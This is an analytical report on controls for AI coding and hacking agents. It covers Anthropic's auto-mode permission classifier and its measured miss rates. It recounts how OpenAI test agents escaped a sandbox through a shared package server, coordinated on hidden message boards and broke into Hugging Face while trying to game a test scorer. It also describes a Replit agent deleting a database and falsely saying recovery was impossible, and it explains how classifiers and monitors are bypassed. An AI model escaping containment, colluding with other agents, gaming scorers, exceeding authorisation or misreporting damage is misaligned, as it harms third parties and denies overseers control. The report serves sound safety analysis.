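The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Results can contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file to take over the agent. Leaving the results out protects the classifier from these instructions, and a separate scan warns the agent about suspicious text before it reads a result.

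This design also hides useful facts from the classifier. If an agent lists the jobs on a shared computer and then cancels one, the classifier cannot determine whether the job's name came from the list or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since supplied a few of the missing facts. The classifier's input now shows which unsaved work a command could discard and whether the destination of a code upload is public.

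The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering irreversible destruction and leaks, weakening security (for example by turning off logging), trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A user can authorise many of these actions by asking for them, but a vague request is not supposed to be enough. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Since the summer, Anthropic has treated sending code or secrets to outsiders as something the classifier should never approve, even on request.

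When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. These limits count only blocked actions, so they don't stop an agent whose harmful actions look acceptable to the classifier.

### How carefully people approve commands

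Anthropic justified the new default by arguing that people were not really reviewing what they approved. Users accepted 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 per cent it had reported in its earlier engineering post. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. Although some of those rejections must have been about the approach rather than safety, they suggest that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

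Many users had also turned off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which in practice allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Anthropic calls them professional testers but gives no details of their programming experience. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text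 changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
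| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval prompts, while the classifier's catch rate did not change. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so a developer could reach 50 within a day. The testers' decline fits older research on complacency and extends it to the approvals that coding agents request.

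The testers had little reason to care about the files in a study environment, and a developer guarding a real database would probably do better. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. It also did not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89 per cent figure is based on much less evidence than 1,053 separate cases would provide. Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor defence against obviously dangerous commands.

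Evidence from real sessions also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Grade 7 meant damage such as deleting rows of live business data from a production database. Harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

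Users chose their own mode, which could explain part of this gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from Anthropic's customers, including one from an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review work equally well.

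### The March error rates and the 52 cases

Anthropic published three sets of error rates for the classifier it launched in March, but not the intervals in the last column, which are calculated from the sample sizes.

| Test | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95 per cent interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude Code for Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
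| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example when the agent uses a password it happened to find. The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

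Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine misses. The usual approximation for the margin of error, with p as the observed rate and n as the number of cases, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 1.96 × √(0.173 × 0.827/52) ≈ 0.10

This gives a range of roughly 7 to 28 per cent. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples and gives 9 to 30 per cent. The interval is wide because each case moves the result by almost two percentage points, so two more misses would have raised the rate from 17 to 21 per cent. Anthropic would need about 1,400 cases to reduce the margin of error to two points. It says the set is small because it can only collect a case when Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone notices.

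That last condition also biases the sample. All 52 actions were ones that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. The sample omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which were probably harder to recognise, so the true miss rate may well be above 17 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the classifier sometimes treated the request as covering this. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully.

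Outside companies have since tested the classifier with Anthropic's cooperation. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on those and on others Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that these figures are not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

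Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each, against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks bypassed, 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three. Because the models resisted nearly every attack even then, the experiment could hardly show whether auto mode added any protection. Neither company compared the classifier with human reviewers, although Anthropic cites both in claiming that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure.

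Security commentators such as Willison (2026) have asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's general aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. The tasks were to cancel computing jobs, delete old stored files or old branches, or restart faulty services. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" permitted the agent to cancel one job but not another with almost the same name.

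Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on each request once, in an isolated environment with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each action with a list of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
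| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the file in which the simulation recorded its jobs or stored files, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. The classifier allowed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

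The miss rate falls from 81 to 64 per cent when the file-deletion task is excluded. That task exaggerates the gap somewhat, because editing a local list does not normally delete anything from a real storage service. But Ji and colleagues point out that the same gap exists wherever a system keeps its state in project files, as some data-processing and configuration tools do.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had seemed wrong to somebody during normal work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier could not see the lists showing which were which. Their rate therefore applies to a difficult class of requests, not the average session. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

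But the two tests overlap on vague requests. Anthropic's engineering post says auto mode is designed to block an agent that guesses at the target of a request such as "clean up old branches" or "cancel my job". Two of the four tasks were very similar to these, and the classifier missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions in one and 53 per cent in the other. The 17 per cent figure should therefore not reassure anyone who gives an agent vague instructions on a shared system.

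Auto mode also made little difference to how often the agent completed tasks safely. The rate was 32.8 per cent with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

A stricter classifier would also block more safe actions. For targets in a production environment, where mistakes matter more, the classifier caught more unsafe actions, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9 to 35 per cent. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) did not test auto mode, but it tested models from several developers on similar decisions and counted 471 needless refusals and 15 unsafe approvals. Many of the worst errors came when the models had evidence that a familiar-looking risk no longer applied.

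### What limits the harm

Auto mode makes a harmful action less likely to run, but it does not limit the damage such an action can do. It comes closest to doing so in its treatment of project files, which version control can restore if someone has saved the earlier version there. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands in time. If the classifier had misjudged the user's consent, nothing else in auto mode would necessarily have stopped them, whereas the FAA does not allow any single failure on an airliner to be catastrophic.

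A sandbox restricts the files and websites that a command can reach, which limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. For that reason, Anthropic's advice at launch, which recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, was better than its current documentation, which requires no isolation and describes a sandbox as additional protection.

The classifier also has to predict a command's consequences mostly from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in a different project the same command can delete the source code.

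Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. It saves the state of an isolated environment, runs the command there without network access and shows a model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the saved state. Wu and colleagues tested Caper and auto mode's rules inside Claude Code with the same agent and the same approving model. On 682 development tasks with built-in hazards, harm occurred in 14.8 per cent with auto mode's rules and 10.0 per cent with Caper. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent with auto mode's rules and 6.9 per cent with Caper.

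These results come from the competing system's developers, who also built the second set of tasks. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier in place of Anthropic's. A different model might do better on the first set, but it would still struggle with the second, because there the request and the command were the same whether or not the tool was harmful. Caper cannot undo a message once it has left the computer, so it has to block network access during the trial run.

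### Whether a person has time to decide

A reactor trip and an F-16 recovery are automatic partly because a person would act too late. Most coding commands have no such deadline. If Claude Code waits ten minutes for permission to delete a folder, the only harm is a ten-minute delay. The safety case for auto mode therefore rests on people being poor reviewers.

Auto mode saves working time and attention. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though this may only be because the most active users adopted it first.

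A bigger difficulty is how little time a person has to override an action. A command can delete a database or publish a password within seconds, and a person may notice too late to stop it. At Nuro, nobody was watching overnight. The only reliable time to intervene is therefore before the action runs, and in auto mode the classifier decides at that point whether to allow it.

Since waiting does so little harm, developers could keep human approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse. People reject 39 per cent of plans, which is some evidence that they take rarer and larger decisions more seriously. Some customers already work this way. The Gusto engineer checks production changes himself, and a manager at the health technology company Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people.

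### Whether the agent and the classifier fail together

The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, and in the test by Ji and colleagues they may have been the same one. Anthropic separates them by giving them different information instead of using different models. The classifier never reads the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent visits, so a persuasive but wrong argument or an instruction hidden in a page cannot mislead both. This removes two common causes of failure. Similarly, the Salem plant's manual switch worked because it did not depend on the undervoltage coils.

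The classifier can still misread a request in the same way as the agent. An overeager agent believes that a request covers more than it does, and the classifier made the same mistake in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Vague requests are therefore hard for both, and a checker misses errors most often when it has trouble with the same cases as the system it checks.

Ghanem's ratio compares how often a checker misses an agent's real errors with how often it misses planted ones. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 17 per cent of the real overeager actions and 11 per cent of the commands planted in the tester study, which gives a rough ratio of 1.6. With only 52 real cases, the true ratio could be from about 0.9 to 2.7, and Anthropic had probably changed the classifier between the two tests. These data are therefore too weak to show whether the agent and the classifier tend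 to fail on the same actions.

In the tester study, having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers rejected only 5 per cent of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. People who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the dangerous commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

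Using another company's model as the classifier would not fully solve the problem either. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different developers, but most of the hidden deletions still went through because neither model had information about what the tool would do. A fixed rule is more independent. Engineers at Nuro use one to forbid recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it, but that rule would not catch a deletion hidden inside a script.

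## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and other actions outside the permitted limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment that it expected to contain them. The test had nothing like auto mode's classifier to check the agents' commands. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

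Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote the second. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them, set the dates and could redact non-public information. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later.

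### The assigned task and the boundary

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program inside the test environment, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do.

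The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI intended the server only to supply software, and the agents to work in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents left each other messages on the server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. The server was therefore part of both the barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between one agent and another. Under the FAA's definition of a single failure, the two barriers would probably count as one safeguard.

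At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied credentials for several internal systems. Within 13 hours of reaching the first server process, they controlled machines in more than one cluster. They also used accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies.

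Early coverage, including a July article in Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. METR found a different main aim. It used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications closely, and the two aims overlap.

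The agents had worked out how to generate correct flags within hours of starting to communicate. They did not simply submit them, because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained the wrong way. METR believes OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. If METR is right about the motive, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

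### How long it took to stop the agents

The table counts from the moment a Hugging Face server first returned internal data to an agent, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

| Date | Event | Time from first access |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, but they let it continue | About 2 weeks before |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package server, and they shut it down | 5 days before |
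| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests with a rebuilt server | About 4 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours after |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | About 2 days after |
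| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 8½ days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |

The available time was therefore long. OpenAI had two weeks after the June alert to prevent the break-in, or longer counting from late May, when an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. But OpenAI's override time was too long to help Hugging Face. OpenAI needed more than eight days to notice the attack, understand it and start stopping its agents, while the attack lasted about two days.

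Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several signs. The failure to act seems more serious. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. Yet OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

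The responders' decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, because an alert about hacking is less alarming during a hacking test and they had no evidence of harm outside the company. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then they knew that agents had gained administrator access to a shared server. OpenAI had fixed the flaw the agents used, but the agents got past the rebuilt server within two days. Salem's staff made a similar mistake when they repaired each faulty breaker without asking what else might fail.

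An unexplained event had weakened the attack on Hugging Face before Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's software had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's systems triggered an alert. The agents read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. On 29 July it was still finding and shutting down another version of the research model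 involved.

### Why so many agents joined

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The statistical models of joint failure described earlier assume that programs do not communicate, so they cannot fully account for this case. The agents also shared an AI model and an objective, either of which could have made them fail together.

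The evidence is strongest for communication because of the timing: hundreds of isolated agents are very unlikely to have made the same discovery on the same morning. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent after one agent found a way to extract Hugging Face's data and another confirmed it. Agents that reached the board later joined almost immediately.

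Sharing also lets every agent use a rare discovery made by one. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. If they work in isolation, fewer than one will get in on average. If they share everything they find, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one finds a way in and all 700 get in.

Some agents also directed others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Several agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to run experiments for the group.

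The shared objective helps explain which agents sought help. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model has solved, and the test's creators believe that many tasks are impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Time may explain part of this difference, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

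About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. METR's main search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 running the research model and 122 running Sol. If these figures are right, roughly 62 per cent of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29 per cent of Sol's. This suggests that the model affected whether agents joined, although the two groups may have had different tasks, starting times and time limits.

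Copies of a model can also produce the same idea without communicating. Agents had set up another message board on the same server about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board had no information about it. Training may explain this. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs because some of those attempts had earned rewards. The model had also trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. Every copy inherited what the model had learned, much as both of Salem's breakers had the same history of neglect.

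The agents did very little to restrain one another. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only one that refused to take part for that reason. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. But among about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did, so having more agents present gave OpenAI no additional warning.

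### What METR's evidence can settle

METR's evidence establishes that communication spread the attack. It cannot show how much the model and the objective each contributed to the rest, because METR selected its records by searching for agents that had used the board. METR therefore has no comparison group of agents that had the same model and an impossible task but never found the board. It also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

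An experiment could separate the causes by giving impossible and solvable tasks to several models, with and without a way to communicate. OpenAI has done a small part of this. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they received the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that instructions and software strongly affect an agent's behavior, even when the model stays the same.

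METR's counts of agents and messages deserve more confidence than its descriptions of the agents' motives. Its coverage of the message board was good, and it found the agent responsible, or a likely one, for 99 of 100 random messages. But the records were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case played down plainly deceptive behaviour. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. About 7 per cent of the records also contained results the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests.

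### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package server from the test environment. It now requires high-risk agents to run in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions. This addresses the main design error, which was relying on a single shared service. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to search for weaknesses in the new barriers, but these models may miss some of the same flaws as its agents, and those flaws would remain until another agent found them.

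OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and METR found no sign that they had disguised their reasoning. But OpenAI claims only that the system would have raised an alert, and an alert was not enough on 27 June.

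A change in the rules for responding may therefore matter more. In June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An hour is short enough if the monitor catches the preparations for an attack, but may be too long once the attack has started. On 11 July agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after the first server returned internal data. In August OpenAI was also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. This would work like a reactor trip, since stopping a test needlessly wastes only computing time and some results. European nuclear regulators, by contrast, set a 30-minute period during which safety should not depend on a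 person acting.

### A deletion that could be reversed and a disclosure that could not

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database. The agent's user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, said it had told him recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data from a snapshot, a stored copy of an earlier state. An agent's account is a poor basis for deciding whether damage is permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

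A snapshot limits the harm even when nobody stops the deletion in time, as long as the agent cannot delete the snapshot too. If the system takes a snapshot once a day, a user could lose up to 24 hours of work.

Snapshots offer no protection when an agent reads something it should not. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August and told the Australian government in September.

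People soon notice a deleted database because the programs that use it stop working, but opening a file may change nothing its owner would notice, so someone has to check the access records to detect it. Immediate detection would not have undone the access, but it would have given the government more time to find out what the agent had seen and to limit any further spread.

The attack on Hugging Face caused both reversible and irreversible harm. The company could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not take back the private code that the agents had copied.

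## Proposed rules for what software agents may do alone

Lemkin got his deleted database back, but nobody could undo an OpenAI agent's reading of Medicare files. Whether an action can be undone is central to Ghanem's July 2026 proposal for deciding which actions an agent may take alone. The proposal covers agents that write, defend and test software. It classifies each type of action separately, so the same agent may need approval for one task and not for another.

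### Five properties and five levels

Ghanem's rule uses five properties of an action:

- Consequence is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important property, because it turns an error into a cost.
- Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
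- Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check the result. Fixed tests and mathematical proofs count most. Another language model counts only if measurement shows that it does not tend to miss the agent's own errors.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action. It is also high if the action changes the defences themselves, such as a detection threshold or a model's training data.

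These properties set the highest level of autonomy that the action may have.

| Level | Who acts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | Quick to undo, low consequence, easy to verify independently and little exposure to attackers |
| L3 | The machine acts within limits set in advance, and a person can veto or halt it | Either reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for human review; or meets all the L4 conditions except one |
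| L2 | The machine prepares the action and waits for approval | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for an informed review |
| L1 | The machine advises and a person acts | Hard to verify, and either high consequence or exposed to attackers |
| L0 | A person does the work | None given |

An action can fit more than one row, and Ghanem does not say which row then applies. He seems to intend the highest matching level, because choosing the strictest would contradict one of his own examples (the blocked address below). But the L3 row would then let an agent wipe a server that had no backup during an attack, if a reliable test confirmed the server was infected. His description of L3 forbids this because it allows only reversible actions of bounded consequence. An organisation that adopts the table therefore needs to adopt the description too.

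### Action envelopes and decisions kept for people

Ghanem calls the limits at L3 an action envelope. An accountable person decides in advance which actions the machine may take and within what bounds. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine then acts at full speed, and staff check a sample of its actions later. An action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

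Ghanem expects that when there are many actions, these sample checks will catch more errors than requiring approval for each one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. The decline in testers' attention in Anthropic's study makes it plausible, but that study did not include sample checks.

Some decisions always stay with people:

- changing what the system is supposed to do
- changing an action envelope
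- accepting the risk that remains
- retraining or replacing a model in any role
- disabling a safeguard
- signing off an incident.

Whoever makes them should not belong to the team that builds or runs the models. Replacing a model may be the hardest of these to control, because many companies rent their models and the supplier decides when to update them.

Ghanem also lists signs that human review has stopped working. One is that the reviewer never overrules a machine with a known error rate. He wants organisations to measure their override time by practising halting the system and recording how long it takes.

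### The rule applied to three actions

Ghanem puts blocking a network address, with automatic expiry, at L3. The action is urgent because an attacker trying 100 stolen passwords a second could make 60,000 attempts during a ten-minute review. It is also easy to reverse. But an attacker may be able to make hostile traffic appear to come from a customer's address, and the agent may have no independent way to check. The action then also fits the L1 row, so Ghanem cannot intend the strictest matching row to apply.

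The effect of blocking an address depends on who uses it. It may belong to one home or to a mobile network with thousands of customers behind it, and Ghanem does not say how many people an agent may cut off. He proposes limiting the rate of blocking, for example to 50 addresses at a time for 30 minutes each. The envelope should also limit renewals, because an agent that renewed a 30-minute block 47 times would cut a customer off for a day. The limit on MCAS had a similar gap, since it covered each activation but not their total.

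A person must approve generated login code before it is merged (L2), because a flaw could let strangers into every account and the merge can usually wait. Programmers can reverse a merge in minutes, but this does not undo any break-ins. The reviewer has to form a judgement before seeing the agent's explanation, because people who read it first tend to adopt its assumptions.

If a company nevertheless counts the merge as reversible, trusts its automatic tests and sees little exposure to attackers, only the consequence fails the L4 conditions, so the rule permits L3. Ghanem has a good reason to be stricter, because automatic analysers don't detect errors in the logic that decides who may do what. But he doesn't say how thorough the tests must be for the company to count the code as verifiable.

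He does not classify deleting customer records. The table applies his rule to three versions of that task, all with little exposure to attackers and no urgency.

| Deletion | Properties | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 records, with no backup | High consequence, irreversible | L2 |
| 50,000 records, with copies kept for 30 days and a fixed rule confirming each deletion | High consequence, reversible, verifiable | L3 |
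| Five duplicate records, with the same safeguards | Low consequence, reversible, verifiable | L4 |

The rule doesn't specify where between five and 50,000 records the consequence becomes high, or how long the copies must be kept. A copy kept for 30 days is useless if staff notice the mistake after 45 days. If the deletion requests arrive by email, where an attacker could forge them, the second version drops to L2 and the third to L3.

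Ghanem calls the paper conceptual and reports no experiments. He leaves the thresholds to each organisation's accountable owner and acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare. Two companies could give the same agent very different powers and both follow the rule. The FAA, by contrast, sets the permitted failure rates itself.

### Autonomy earned through a good record

The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Unusual behaviour, such as agents using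 a package server to exchange messages, is a useful addition to Ghanem's properties because it concerns what the agent is doing and not only the type of action.

Bengio and colleagues also think that operators can relax approval requirements for agents that have performed reliably. This is sensible, but a good record justifies less autonomy than it may seem to. If an agent completes n independent actions without a serious error, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 actions without a serious error, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or three serious errors a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions daily. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones.

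Rabanser and colleagues offer more informative measures than a count of successes. They ran 15 models from three companies on two sets of tasks, five times per task. One measure is consistency, which they calculate for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because users know what to expect from it.

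The models were released over about two years, during which accuracy rose much more than reliability. Most handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that passes a test with one wording may therefore fail with another.

Rabanser and colleagues want stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work unattended. They suggest requiring minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to live use, but do not propose figures. They also left out deliberate attacks, so a high score does not answer Ghanem's question about adversarial exposure.

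### Limits by environment and by speed

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The limits depend on the type of action and on where it happens, such as in production (the live system) or staging (a rehearsal copy of it).

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
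| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

Under these limits an agent could never delete live customer records, whereas Ghanem's rule allows it at least with approval. The Kubernetes design is cruder but easier to enforce, because software can identify a deletion in production without estimating its consequences. However, staff must carry out legitimate deletions another way.

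Each agent may also make only a limited number of changes in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent and calls a person after repeated failed repairs or repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. An approval covers only the exact command that the person saw, and it expires. This rule about approvals would prevent some of the errors in which auto mode's classifier treated a vague remark as consent. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works, and accepts that a permitted action can still be wrong.

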